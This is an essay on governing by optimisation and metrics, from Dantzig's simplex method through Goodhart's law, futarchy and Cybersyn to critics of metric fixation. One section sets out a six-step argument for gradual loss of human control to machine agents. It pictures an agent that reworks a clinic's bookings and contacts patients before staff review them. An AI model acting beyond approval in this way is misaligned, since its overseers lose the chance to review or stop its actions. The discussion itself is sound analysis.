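# Governing society by optimisation, and the handing of control to machine agents

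## What optimisation is and how it became a way to govern

Optimisation means choosing the action that makes a stated number as large or as small as possible within stated limits. Its modern form dates from the 1940s, when military planners had more possible schedules than anyone could compare. Engineers, economists and programmers took it up, and a looser version has since spread through public life. Schools, police forces, universities and companies state their goals as numbers and judge decisions by whether the numbers improve. Some people argue that a society run this way will hand its decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems can improve numbers faster and more cheaply than people can. Almost every part of that argument is disputed, including whether the outcome would be bad.

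### The parts of an optimisation problem

An optimisation problem has three parts. The decision variables are the quantities the planner can choose. The objective function is the formula whose value the planner wants to raise or lower. The constraints are the limits a plan must respect. A plan is feasible if it respects every constraint, and a feasible plan is optimal if no other feasible plan scores better on the objective function.

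Take a clinic with 40 hours of appointment time. A short visit takes 1 hour and scores 3 points, a long visit takes 2 hours and scores 5, and at most 20 short visits are possible. Write x for the number of short visits and y for the number of long ones. The manager's problem is then:

maximise 3x + 5y

subject to x + 2y ≤ 40, x ≤ 20, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

An hour of short visits is worth 3 points and an hour of long visits 2.5, so the manager should schedule as many short visits as the limit allows and give the remaining time to long ones. That makes 20 short and 10 long visits, which score 60 + 50 = 110 points. Long visits alone would score 100.

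Now suppose that a long visit scores 7. The old plan is worth 130 points, but 20 long visits and no short ones are worth 140, so that becomes the best plan. All 20 short visits have gone, although the clinic has the same doctors, hours and patients. The tipping point is a weight of 6, at which both plans score 120. Raising the weight of a long visit from 2 to 5 doesn't change the best plan, but raising it from 5.9 to 6.1 removes every short visit. Somebody has to decide beforehand, on other grounds, whether a long visit is worth 5 points or 7, because no calculation within the problem can settle it.

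### Dantzig's problem at the Pentagon

The mathematician George Dantzig gave the method its modern form. According to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he worked in the Combat Analysis Branch at US Army Air Forces headquarters during the Second World War. He returned to the Pentagon in 1946 as mathematical adviser to the Air Force comptroller, and his colleagues there challenged him to mechanise planning by finding a faster way to compute a timed programme of deployment, training and supply.

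Dantzig (1981), in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, illustrated the difficulty with the task of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs. Each of the 4,900 possible pairings of a man with a job is a decision variable that equals 1 or 0. Each man needs a job and each job needs a man, which makes 140 constraints. There are 70 factorial complete assignments, which is more than 10^100. An Earth full of computers, each checking a billion assignments a second since the big bang, could not have checked them all.

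Planners therefore did not compare the alternatives at all. Albers, Reid and Dantzig (1986), in *An Interview with George B. Dantzig*, record his contempt for the usual practice. Officers would announce that the goal was to win the war, and then lay down ground rules that had no traceable connection with it. When those in charge claimed to have considered all the alternatives, Dantzig said, "this is so much garbage". (This is an inventor's account of the thing he replaced, and the officers might have told it differently.)

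Dantzig and his colleague Marshall Wood reviewed thousands of wartime situations and found that they could restate almost all of the ground rules in the form of a linear programme, a problem in which the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums, as in the clinic. That still left an astronomical number of feasible plans. Dantzig first tried to write more ground rules for choosing among them, but he gave this up and by the middle of 1947 had replaced those extra rules with an objective function.

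This substitution matters more to the history of government than the algebra does. Before it, a leader chose among feasible plans using what Dantzig called "experience" and "mature judgment" (the quotation marks are his). Afterwards, a formula ranked the plans. The leader still had some discretion, because somebody had to write the formula, just as somebody has to set the clinic's weights. Dantzig recognised this, telling Albers and colleagues that a messy practical problem can be formulated mathematically in several ways, and that only detailed knowledge of the problem can show whether the convenient formulation is acceptable.

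### The simplex algorithm and its spread

A model was of little use without a way to solve it. Dantzig visited the economist Tjalling Koopmans in Chicago in June 1947, expecting economists to have a method, but learned that they had none. That August he proposed his own, the simplex method (also called the simplex algorithm), as he confirmed in an interview in INFORMS's *George Dantzig*.

On a graph, the clinic's feasible plans fill a four-sided area whose corners are no visits, 20 short visits, 20 short and 10 long visits, and 20 long visits. When the objective and the constraints are linear, at least one best plan lies at a corner, so the planner can ignore plans that aren't at corners. The method starts at a corner, follows an edge along which the score rises to the next corner, and repeats this until no edge raises the score. One route through the clinic's plans runs from 0 points to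 60 (20 short visits) and then to 110 (20 short and 10 long). It ends there because giving up two short visits loses 6 points and makes room for a long visit worth only 5. If a long visit is worth 7, the same exchange gains a point, and the route continues to the corner with 20 long visits.

Dantzig at first rejected the procedure as hopelessly inefficient, since a large problem might have an enormous number of corners. But he found it very hard to construct a problem that needed many moves. By the 1980s a computer running the simplex method could solve the problem of the 70 men in a split second.

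The method assumes that relations are linear. When Dantzig presented it to a meeting of economists and statisticians, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that "we all know the world is non-linear". The mathematician John von Neumann replied on Dantzig's behalf that people should use the method if their application satisfied its axioms, and not otherwise. Dantzig later conceded that Hotelling was right about the world, but added that linear inequalities approximate most of the relations that planners meet in practice. Von Neumann's condition is strict, and it is easy to forget once the method has a reputation.

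A planner could apply the military's model to a factory or an economy just by renaming its rows and columns. Koopmans saw this quickly and drew in young economists, including Kenneth Arrow, Paul Samuelson and Herbert Simon. Commercial applications began in 1951. Steel companies used linear programming to evaluate iron ores, and the Federal Energy Administration used it to compare energy policies. Others used it or proposed it for scheduling refineries, controlling pollution and balancing the racial composition of schools. In a critique of the whole trend, published in The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization*, the writer Phil Tinline traces optimisation's further spread into aircraft design, supply chains, investment portfolio theory and then software. He notes that engineers often lead American technology companies and manage their staff as they would a program, by measuring results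 against precise objectives.

In public management the idea took a looser form. A ministry sets a numerical target for its schools, rewards those that raise the number, and leaves them to work out how, without solving any equations. The motive was still close to Dantzig's. The Ideas Letter cites the historian Theodore Porter for the view that governments came to rely on numbers to escape the subjective judgement of leaders. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* describes how reformers repeatedly begin with extreme optimism about using statistics to guide society rationally, and can become unduly pessimistic when change does not follow.

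The looser form also deals with teachers, police officers and bankers, who, unlike Dantzig's crates of spare parts, behave differently when a planner measures them. This difference causes most of the later trouble.

### Metrics, proxies and two laws about them

A metric is a number that an institution uses to track or reward performance. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. One number can be both. The clinic's points are a metric, and they are also a proxy for patients' health if that is what the manager cares about. Manheim (2020) observes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that people use metrics both to measure a system and to motivate those who work in it, and that careless use can distort the system and undermine the original goal. Proxy failure occurs when raising the proxy eventually sets back the goal it stands for. Exactly when this happens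 is partly a mathematical question.

Two laws from the 1970s describe the problem. The first, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that around 1970 he and others at the Bank of England found what looked like a stable relationship between the quantity of money, national income and interest rates. The Bank cited this as one argument for abolishing direct controls on bank lending, since interest rates alone should be enough to control the quantity of money. The new regime began in 1971, and the relationship soon broke down. In 1972 and 1973 lending and the broad measure of money grew far faster than it implied. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart argues that banks, now free to compete, bid for deposits with much more attractive interest rates.

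Goodhart was more intrigued by a pattern across countries. Such relationships broke down in most developed economies in those years, and the worst breakdown almost always affected the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain, the relationship held for the narrow measure, which the Bank had not preferred. Goodhart turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. He wrote that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", in the wording that *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives as the original.

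The familiar version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, attributes it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 article *'Improving ratings'* was about the "audit explosion" in British universities. Goodhart wrote about a relationship between quantities that broke down when a central bank relied on it, whereas Strathern wrote about the measure itself. Current usage follows Strathern, usually in the weaker form that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

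Campbell's law comes from the evaluation of social programmes. The American psychologist Donald Campbell set it out in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. The more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the social process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid private contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, with fees based on the children's gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the test, so the scores lost their meaning and the children got worse teaching.

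Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He still thought tests might well be valuable indicators of achievement where teachers aim at general competence rather than at the scores. Manheim credits Campbell with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with finding it independently.

### Judgement, delegation and machine agents

Judgement here means deciding a particular case by experience and reasons, including whether the goal or the rule fits the case. A receptionist uses judgement in giving a frightened patient a long appointment although a short one would score better, as does a manager who decides that the scoring is wrong. Delegation means giving a person, a body or a machine the power to make decisions that one would otherwise make oneself.

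A program that uses the simplex method returns a timetable that the clinic's staff can discard, so running it is not yet delegation in this sense. A machine agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools without approval of each step. If such a system had access to the clinic's booking software and an instruction to raise the score, it could move appointments, write to patients and rearrange the following week before anyone had looked at the timetable. The staff might still have human oversight, meaning that a person can review, change or stop a machine's decision, but they would have to use it in time.

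### The argument in six steps

The argument that optimisation leads to machine control is a reconstruction from the work of several authors. Critics of measurement such as Tinline supply mainly its beginning and end, and writers on AI supply the middle. Few of them would endorse all six steps.

1. Institutions state their goals as numbers. Defenders of measurement welcome this as a gain in honesty and accuracy. Those who deny that society is an optimisation problem attack it at the root, on the ground that no formula can stand for what a society wants.

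2. Whoever improves the number gains the claim to decide. Critics of metric-driven institutions concentrate on this step, because it allows a good score to displace the judgement of experienced people. The dispute over when maximising a measure harms its goal bears on it too: if the score and the goal come apart, the claim fails.

3. Machines improve the number faster or more cheaply than people do. The dispute here is largely empirical. It concerns the kinds of decision in which machines outperform people, and whether a person who oversees a machine still exercises judgement or merely approves what it proposes.

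4. Rivals who refuse to delegate fall behind. Companies and states may delegate reluctantly if their competitors have already done so. The open question is how strong this pressure is, and whether law or agreement between rivals can hold it back.

5. Control, once given, is hard to recover. People who think of AI as one more bureaucracy or market dispute this step above all, since societies have long lived with both and have sometimes reformed them. Their opponents reply that bureaucracies and markets depend on human participants, and that machine agents may not.

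6. What nobody measured is lost. This step turns a change in who decides into a harm. It depends on whether the proxies leave out something that matters, and on whether human judgement had been protecting it.

The first three steps describe a voluntary arrangement, no more alarming in principle than a company hiring an accountant. Steps 4 and 5 make it compulsory and lasting. None of the six steps requires a machine with hostile aims, or even one that malfunctions. A reader could also accept the first five and welcome the result, if they think the numbers capture most of what matters and that human decision-makers were never very good.

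Step 2 is the easiest to overlook because it can be read either as a description of how institutions behave or as a claim about who *ought* to decide. The description is plausible, and the history of linear programming after 1947 gives it some support. The claim runs into the problem from the clinic example. A manager who reaches 110 points has shown skill at scoring points, but that is no evidence of whether a long visit should count for 5 points or 7.

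## The case for deciding by measurement and machine

Defenders of measurement share Dantzig's suspicion of "experience" and "mature judgment", which they say nobody else can check. If the manager of the clinic books long visits on the strength of thirty years in the job, a nurse who disagrees can only decide whether to trust her. If the manager writes down how many points a long visit is worth, the nurse can dispute the figure, and anyone can check by hand the plan that follows from it. The figure may still be wrong, but people can see what they are arguing about and, a year later, look at what the plan did.

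Defenders also want digital systems compared fairly with human officials. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) treat officials' routines as algorithms too. They argue that public bodies should ask which kind works better and adopt digital algorithms case by case, where they would demonstrably improve on the status quo. Much of the case for measurement therefore consists of evidence that the status quo is worse than it looks.

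### Consistency and the problem of noise

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They distinguish noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, from bias, which is error that tends to go in one direction.

Suppose a clinic visit takes 30 minutes. Two receptionists who both allow 40 minutes have a bias of 10 minutes and no noise. If one allows 20 minutes and the other 40, their average is right and all the error is noise. The mean squared error, the average of the squared errors, is 100 in both cases. In general, it equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, where noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Bias and noise therefore contribute to error in exactly the same way, as Sibony and Sunstein say in *Noise*, a summary of their book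 with Kahneman.

An organisation can measure its noise without knowing the right answer. In the method Collins describes, the gap between two people's judgements of the same case is divided by their average. Quotes of $200 and $400 differ by $200 and average $300, so the score is two-thirds. In the book's survey of 828 senior executives, the median estimate of the variation between experts was 10%. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that an audit of one insurance company found a median difference of 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies, and 43% between adjusters settling identical claims. Kahneman told Issues in Science and Technology (2022) that the company had been completely unaware of the problem.

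The most troubling figures come from criminal courts. Bownds (2021) reproduces the authors' account of a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges sentenced the defendants in the same 16 cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by an average of 3.5 years. All the judges agreed on a prison term in only three cases, according to Big Brains, a University of Chicago podcast. The cases were hypothetical, so no judge could have noticed something in a defendant's manner that the others had missed, which makes it hard to defend the variation as superior insight. The podcast also describes one judge who admitted 5% of asylum seekers and another who admitted 88%, but this is weaker evidence because the two heard different applicants.

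Noise has several sources, which Sunstein (2023) illustrates with disability benefits in *Using Algorithms in Governance*. One judge may be consistently stricter than another, and any judge may be harsher when tired. A judge may also be sceptical of claims based on depression but not of those based on chronic pain, while a colleague does the opposite. Sibony and Sunstein say that this last source is often the largest and that it reflects people's values and tastes. It is also the hardest to condemn outright, since defenders of judgement might call these differences conscience or expertise. Critics of noise can reply that claimants do not choose their judge and should not have to depend on that judge's tastes.

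Rules can make decisions more consistent without a machine. Judge Marvin Frankel campaigned against erratic sentencing in the 1970s, and in 1984 Congress passed a law that led to mandatory sentencing guidelines. By the podcast's figures, harsh judges gave sentences almost three months longer than other judges while the guidelines were mandatory. The gap doubled after the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, and the disparity between Black and white defendants convicted of the same crime also grew. Many judges hated the guidelines, arguing that they had seen the offender and the commission that wrote the rules had not.

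Algorithms take the same idea further. Sunstein claims they "give the same answer every time", although he accepts that the answer may be biased or badly mistaken. That is true of a fixed formula, but the language models inside many machine agents usually generate words partly at random and can answer the same question in different ways. The economist Arnold Kling, writing for Econlib, draws the conclusion that worries critics: if reducing noise means asking people to behave like machines, computers will eventually take over the work.

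### Favouritism, accountability and capacity

Prejudice is a form of bias, so consistency alone does not remove it. Sunstein argues in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) that a formula can still help, because it uses statistical predictors instead of the mental shortcuts people rely on. His example in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) is Current Offense Bias, his term for judges' tendency to give too much weight to the present charge when setting bail. He concedes that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if discrimination shaped its data or the outcome it predicts.

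Deciding by formula also limits favouritism, because an official can't help a cousin if the formula takes no account of family ties. Albania's government appealed to this advantage in 2025 when it gave an AI system the title of minister and responsibility for public tenders. A corrupt official might still bias the formula, but if it is public, an investigator can examine one document instead of thousands of private conversations.

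Publication also helps outsiders to see failure. In *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, his chapter in *Beyond Transparency* (2013), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly recalls learning that a US government job-search site for veterans cost $5 million a year. He asked how many people used it and was told "A couple of hundred", which works out at roughly $25,000 per user. He then asked a senior official whether anyone routinely calculated the cost per user of government websites, and the official said that it would be a good idea. The site may have been defensible, but nobody had needed to defend it because nobody had calculated its cost per user.

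The argument from capacity is that some officials have too many cases to give each one the patient attention that the word "judgement" suggests. In 2013, judges at the US Social Security Administration decided 629,337 disability claims and immigration judges completed 253,942 matters, according to *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*. The office that hears Medicare appeals issued 79,377 decisions that year and received 384,151 new filings, nearly five for every case it decided. A government could hire more judges, so the argument depends on how much the public will pay.

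Oxford Law Blogs (2017) describes two ways of using machines to relieve the pressure. "Adjudicating by algorithm" would settle individual matters such as benefits and licences, and "regulating by robot" would choose among possible rules. Practice has often been more modest. Bell (2021) reports that the Social Security Administration used machine learning to estimate which disability claims were likely to succeed and moved those to the front of the queue, while a judge still decided each one. Even this limited use may make a claimant with an unusual but valid case wait longer.

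### O'Reilly's algorithmic regulation

O'Reilly wants government to work more like a car's electronics, which adjust the mixture of fuel and air continually to balance efficiency against emissions. His design, algorithmic regulation, has four steps:

1. Decide what outcome the regulation is for.
2. Measure in real time whether it is being achieved.
3. Let algorithms adjust the rules as new data arrive.
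4. Check periodically, and in more depth, whether the algorithms themselves are correct.

One of his examples is the speed limit. The desired outcome is a safe road. Sensors report traffic and weather, and software lowers the limit in fog and raises it when the weather is clear and the road is empty. Engineers periodically check whether collisions have fallen.

Under O'Reilly's proposal, legislatures would keep control of "goals, rights, outcomes, authorities, and limits", while detailed regulations would change as often as programmers change their code. He admires the way Google rewrites its search rules when it detects a new kind of spam. US financial regulators, by comparison, use algorithms to flag hedge funds with suspiciously good results, but then spend a long time investigating and negotiating over each one.

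O'Reilly's best existing example is the central bank, which has clear aims and publishes regular measurements. The example is awkward because Goodhart's law came out of the Bank of England's experience in the early 1970s. A defender could answer that the Bank's trouble was with an intermediate indicator, the quantity of money, and that O'Reilly's fourth step is meant to catch such breakdowns.

It is harder to say whether the legislature can keep control of the goals. Somebody has to decide how much delay to drivers is worth avoiding one injury. O'Reilly wants laws written broadly so that they last, but the more broadly a law states its goal, the more of these decisions it leaves to whoever writes the software. In 2014 McCormick asked him whether contested values rule out the "deep understanding of the desired outcome" that his first step requires. In an essay excerpted in P2P Foundation's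 *Evgeny Morozov on the dangers of Algorithmic Regulation*, the critic Evgeny Morozov calls the result "politics without politics", because it treats disagreement as something more data will resolve.

O'Reilly's own example of taxis supports them. He argues that customer ratings on services such as Uber protect passengers better than government rules do. Ratings may well measure what passengers want, but they don't measure drivers' earnings or traffic in the city centre, and making those count would take a political decision. His safeguards would help with a narrower problem. He wants regulators to test results against the original goal as well as the current rules, to open the data to inspection wherever possible, and to stop agencies from reusing data for new purposes. He accepts that without such limits the added power could lead to abuse.

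### Hanson's futarchy

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson argued that democracies use knowledge badly because voters have little incentive to inform themselves and expert advisers have no clear incentive to be right. He proposed a system called futarchy, in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and oversee its calculation. A proposal becomes law when betting markets clearly indicate that it would raise that measure.

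For a proposed motorway, the welfare measure might be an index combining income and environmental quality. An asset would pay its owner $1 for every point on the index in ten years' time. Traders would buy and sell it in two markets, one that applies if the motorway goes ahead and one that applies if it does not.

The price settles at $62 in the first market and $58 in the second. Traders therefore expect the index to be 4 points higher with the motorway, and the proposal passes. The operator cancels every trade in the rejection market and returns the money. If the index stands at 65 ten years later, someone who bought at $62 gains $3 and the seller loses $3. If it stands at 60, the buyer loses $2. (The example ignores interest.)

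Cancellation lets traders bet on the effects of a policy without guessing its chances of approval. If a trader expects the index to reach 66 with the motorway, and the probability of approval is p, her expected gain from buying at $62 is p × (66 − 62), or 4p dollars, which is positive unless approval is impossible. Her purchases push the price up until somebody who disagrees starts to sell. People who know nothing about motorways stay out or lose money, as Hanson intends.

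The evidence that markets forecast well is decent, but it comes from easier questions than predicting welfare. In *Futarchy*, a short manifesto, Hanson cites racetrack odds that improve on the experts, orange juice futures that improve on official weather forecasts, and markets that beat Hewlett-Packard's own forecasts of printer sales. He also says election markets beat opinion polls, although Gelman (2005), in *Questions about Futarchy*, objects that a poll is a snapshot and not a forecast. These bets settle fairly soon and predict things that are easy to define, unlike bets on a welfare index ten years ahead.

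Market prices can also reflect the reasons for a decision rather than its effects. *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* describes a hypothetical in which Tesla's board runs two markets in the company's share price, one conditional on firing Elon Musk and one on keeping him. A reader's comment on *Futarchy Details*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, explains how such a scheme could go wrong. If a board would fire its chief executive only in a crisis, traders will expect the share price to be low after a firing because of the crisis. The price then gives no guidance on whether firing him would help.

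Hanson's main answer is to let the market make the decision at a fixed time, so traders don't have to guess what a board will learn in the meantime. If doubts remain, the operator could adopt proposals at random, perhaps 1% of the time, and cancel the trades on all other decisions. He admits that random decisions would be costly. His slides, *Conditional Markets*, list thin trading as another problem, and in the blog post he proposes subsidies to attract more traders.

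Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he would change how democracy gathers information but not how it handles values. The motorway example shows how much would then depend on those values. Suppose all traders agree that the motorway would add 6 points to the income part of the index and take 2 from the environmental part. With equal weights, the index gains 4 points. If parliament triples the environmental weight, the gain falls to zero, and at any higher weight the markets would reject the motorway, even though the traders' forecasts have not changed. Lobbyists would therefore try to change the weights. This might still be an improvement, because a weight applies to every later proposal, so a lobby that inflates one to get its motorway may come to regret it.

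Values also enter where nobody has voted on them. Hanson's hardest unsolved problem is redistribution. Suppose an organisation's chosen measure is the capital invested in it, which so far is $100. If someone offers $1 more in return for 60% of the ownership, the offer raises the measure, so the markets might approve it. To prevent such deals, he considers laws, social norms, and a deeper layer of rules that is harder to change. In optimisation terms these are constraints, and people would have to write them as carefully as the objective.

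Futarchy has had few trials, and no country has used it to govern itself. Ethereum's *An Introduction to Futarchy* (2014) describes a version for countries, charities or companies in which the policy with the higher average price wins. Hanson reports that MetaDAO, an online organisation, had used conditional markets for important decisions for about a year, as had a foreign government health body he could not name.

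### Beer's Cybersyn

Chile's socialist government, under President Salvador Allende, tried a different kind of feedback in the early 1970s. *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance* (Hughes, 2018) recounts that Stafford Beer, a British theorist of cybernetics (the study of control and communication through feedback), advised a group that built a computer hub to coordinate the economy. The project became known as Cybersyn.

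State-run factories sent daily figures, such as output and absenteeism, to Santiago by telex. A program compared each figure with its expected range. If a figure fell outside the range, the warning went first to the factory, whose managers had a set time to fix the problem. The next level of management heard about it only if they failed.

Defenders cite Beer's design as control by feedback without central command. O'Reilly and Hanson let people choose the goals, and Beer's design also let those on the spot choose the first remedy. Morozov, as quoted in P2P Foundation's *Open Data and the Future of Civic Innovation*, sees the same cybernetic principle in O'Reilly's scheme, although Beer's and O'Reilly's politics were far apart. Beer's division of labour depended on ministers' restraint, because every factory's figures were already in Santiago and a minister in a hurry could ask to see them.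 The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before its designers had finished it, so it offers little evidence on whether ministers would have held back for long.

Poor data is a further difficulty. Hughes notes that Soviet planners also embraced cybernetics, but that computers were scarce, collecting the data for a single plan took years, and enterprises' reports were notoriously useless. Better technology can solve the first two problems, but it helps less with false reports, which factories have a reason to send if honest ones bring trouble. Hughes thinks Walmart, which forecasts demand and reorders stock for more than 11,000 stores, shows that planning on this scale is now feasible. But Walmart can count goods at the till, and it buys from suppliers who compete in markets.

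### Hughes's case for algorithmic government

Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist, makes the broadest of these arguments. He says a bureaucracy is already a kind of algorithm, and automating it simply removes the bureaucrats and the paper, making it cheaper, faster and fairer. He cites a Deloitte estimate that governments could soon automate up to another third of public-sector working hours, through tasks such as processing forms and monitoring fraud. (A machine agent might go further and take a claim from application to payment without an official handling it.) He calls the steady replacement of human government "desirable and inevitable".

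He cares who controls it. He considers decisions about policy and resources "inescapably political", and thinks algorithms can serve elites just as bureaucracies can. He therefore wants citizens to have their own automated tools for watching the powerful, debating and organising. Kenyans have used an app to report election violence, for example, and Helsinki publishes its council's decisions in a form that other software can use. He rejects the idea of a benevolent AI ruler that would work out what people really want, comparing it to a Communist Party claiming to know the workers' true interests.

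People would supervise the machinery as well as choose the goals. But Hughes writes that town hall meetings, journalists, non-profit associations and demonstrations are inadequate to the task, and that only "cyborg citizens", with brains linked to machines, will be able to keep up. His essay therefore implies that, without that technology, ordinary citizens could not control the system he recommends.

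### What defenders say about the unmeasured

Critics often object that all these schemes ignore whatever nobody can count. Hanson replies that representatives can add measures of happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment to gross domestic product. He thinks that gross domestic product alone may already be good enough, since it is not hard to tell a rich, satisfied nation from a poor, miserable one after the fact.

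Sibony and Sunstein prefer to add structure to human judgement where they cannot replace it. For example, an employer can rate a candidate's diligence, experience and references separately before forming an overall view. On the podcast, Sunstein advises people to delay their intuition rather than ignore it. He and Sibony also accept that people may reasonably expect a hearing from a qualified human, and that algorithms should not be used everywhere. In *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, Mills (2023) largely accepts Sunstein's theory but argues that anyone applying it must also consider empirical and technical limits.

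The defenders' most effective reply returns to the comparison with existing officials. A critic who shows that a formula leaves something out also has to show that human decision-makers protect it. An underwriter whose price differs from a colleague's by 55% is not obviously responding to something valuable that a formula would miss.

Even this comparison depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a benefits formula wrongly refuses 1,000 people and wrongly pays 5,000, while officials handling the same claims wrongly refuse 3,000 and wrongly pay 1,000. The officials make fewer mistakes, 4,000 against 6,000. But if a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, the formula does better, with a weighted error total of 8,000 against 10,000. The two are level when a refusal counts double. Sunstein accepts that people may have to decide which kind of error is worse, and until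 they do, they cannot say whether the machine or the official does better.

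## What critics of metric-driven institutions say about the loss of judgement

Historians, social scientists and philosophers have tried to work out what human judgement had been protecting, mainly by studying institutions that replaced it with numbers. They agree that something was lost, but they describe different ways it happened. Officials may surrender their judgement to protect themselves from outsiders. A ruler may destroy other people's judgement without noticing. Professionals may keep theirs but have less and less time to use it. People may also give it up gladly because they enjoy pursuing a number.

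### Numbers as protection for distrusted officials

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that professions adopt strict numerical rules mainly when outsiders distrust them and they are too weak to insist on using their own judgement.

He compared two bodies of state engineers. The French Corps des Ponts et Chaussées recruited from the École Polytechnique, and its members had the standing of an administrative elite. In the nineteenth century they made sophisticated calculations of the costs and benefits of roads, canals and railways, but they used the results as they saw fit, and few people outside the corps could demand a fixed method. The US Army Corps of Engineers worked under constant attack. Railways and electricity companies objected to its dams, rival federal agencies wanted the same rivers, and members of Congress wanted projects for their districts. A law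 of 1936 allowed federal flood-control projects only where benefits exceeded costs. Over the following decades the Corps and its rivals wrote ever more detailed rules for counting benefits, because an opponent could attack any figure that rested on an engineer's opinion. The American engineers were no less skilled than the French, but they gave up discretion because people trusted rules more than engineers' judgement.

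Numbers can do this job because people can use them without knowing the local context. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) takes an example from Porter. Land in England was once measured in hides. A hide was as much land as an average family needed to live on, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor ground. A king who gave each soldier a hide gave each of them a living, which he could not ensure by giving each ten acres, since some of that land might be bog. But only local people could tell how big a hide was in a given place. Large governments prefer acres because a distant office can administer them without knowing anything about the soil.

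The Ideas Letter reports Porter's warning that no government can count everything and that choosing what to leave out is an intensely political decision. He did not, however, conclude that numbers are bad.

### Legibility and practical knowledge

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that governments have to simplify a society before they can tax or plan it, which he called making it legible. He described a resulting loss that the officials responsible could not see. His opening example is scientific forestry, which officials in Prussia and Saxony developed in the late eighteenth century to secure revenue from timber.

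The foresters began by estimating how much saleable wood a forest held, using tables for a standard tree. Then they remade the forest to fit the tables, clearing the undergrowth, felling the mixed woodland and planting a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows. An inexperienced crew could now manage the forest from a chart. The first crop did very well because it lived off soil that the old forest had built up, but later generations of spruce produced 20 to 30% less wood, by one estimate that Scott cites. Foresters eventually put out nesting boxes and ant colonies to replace creatures that the tables had left out. Villagers suffered much sooner, because they lost the grazing, firewood, food and medicines that the old forest had given them, none of which counted as timber.

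Spruce takes most of a century to mature, so for a long time the foresters saw no reason in the yield figures to stop. Villagers might have warned them earlier, because they had what Scott calls *mētis*, the practical skill that people acquire by working in one place for years. But people cannot easily write this skill down, and the foresters could not enter it in a table.

Scott thought that simplification leads to disaster only in combination with other conditions. His worst cases also had planners with great faith in redesigning society scientifically, a state willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. This is an important limit on his argument, since a working democracy should lack at least the last two.

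### Work made checkable

Professionals can react to being measured. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, wrote about them in *The Audit Society* (1997), which asked why Britain had begun to audit its hospitals, schools and universities much as it audited company accounts.

An auditor can't sit through every lecture, but can check whether the university has a procedure for assuring the quality of lectures and whether staff have followed it. Organisations therefore build up the parts of their work that leave a record. Power described two possible results. Sometimes a small office produces the paperwork and everyone else carries on as before, which wastes money but leaves professional judgement mostly alone. Sometimes the requirements change the work itself, and a lecturer starts to plan her course around what an assessor will be able to verify. She is still free to use her judgement, but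 paperwork takes up the time she would have spent on it.

The historian Jerry Muller came to the subject through his experience of chairing an academic department, a job that, as The New Atlantis remarks, now consists largely of manipulating measures of "learning outcomes". In *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018) he described metric fixation, his name for the belief that numerical indicators can and should replace judgement based on experience. It has three steps:

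1. An institution replaces practitioners' judgement with standardised measures of comparative performance.
2. It publishes the measures, in the belief that publicity makes people accountable.
3. It attaches money or reputation to the scores, in the belief that this is how to motivate people.

Muller thinks much of the damage comes with the third step. If a health authority publishes surgeons' death rates, some surgeons will avoid the sickest patients. Reactor's *Gaming, Metrics, and The Value of Ignoring Recipes* (2026) reports that some American schools met their test score targets by pushing out their weakest pupils. Rewards can also crowd out better motives. The New Atlantis describes a professional ethos in which people value the work for its own sake and put clients' interests above cost, but being paid by the score gives them a reason to stop doing so.

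Muller accepts measurement under certain conditions. He thinks metrics help when practitioners have helped design them, when the figures are worth the effort of collecting them, and when staff use them to find problems rather than to earn bonuses. He also trusts metrics more when the thing measured cannot react to them, as with Dantzig's crates. One of his examples of success is a programme in Michigan's intensive care units that reduced infections from catheters. Staff followed a short checklist and saw their own infection rates. They already wanted their patients to live, so they did not need to be paid to pay attention to the rates.

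### Value capture

None of these accounts depends on people changing their minds about what matters, but the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is interested in what happens when they do. He tells of a couple, John and Shelley, who wore step counters on a European holiday. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goal. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship; the step count was simply clearer than anything else they cared about.

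He calls this value capture, and defines it by three conditions:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present them with an explicit version of some value, typically one that is simplified, standardised or quantified.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their practical reasoning in that part of life.

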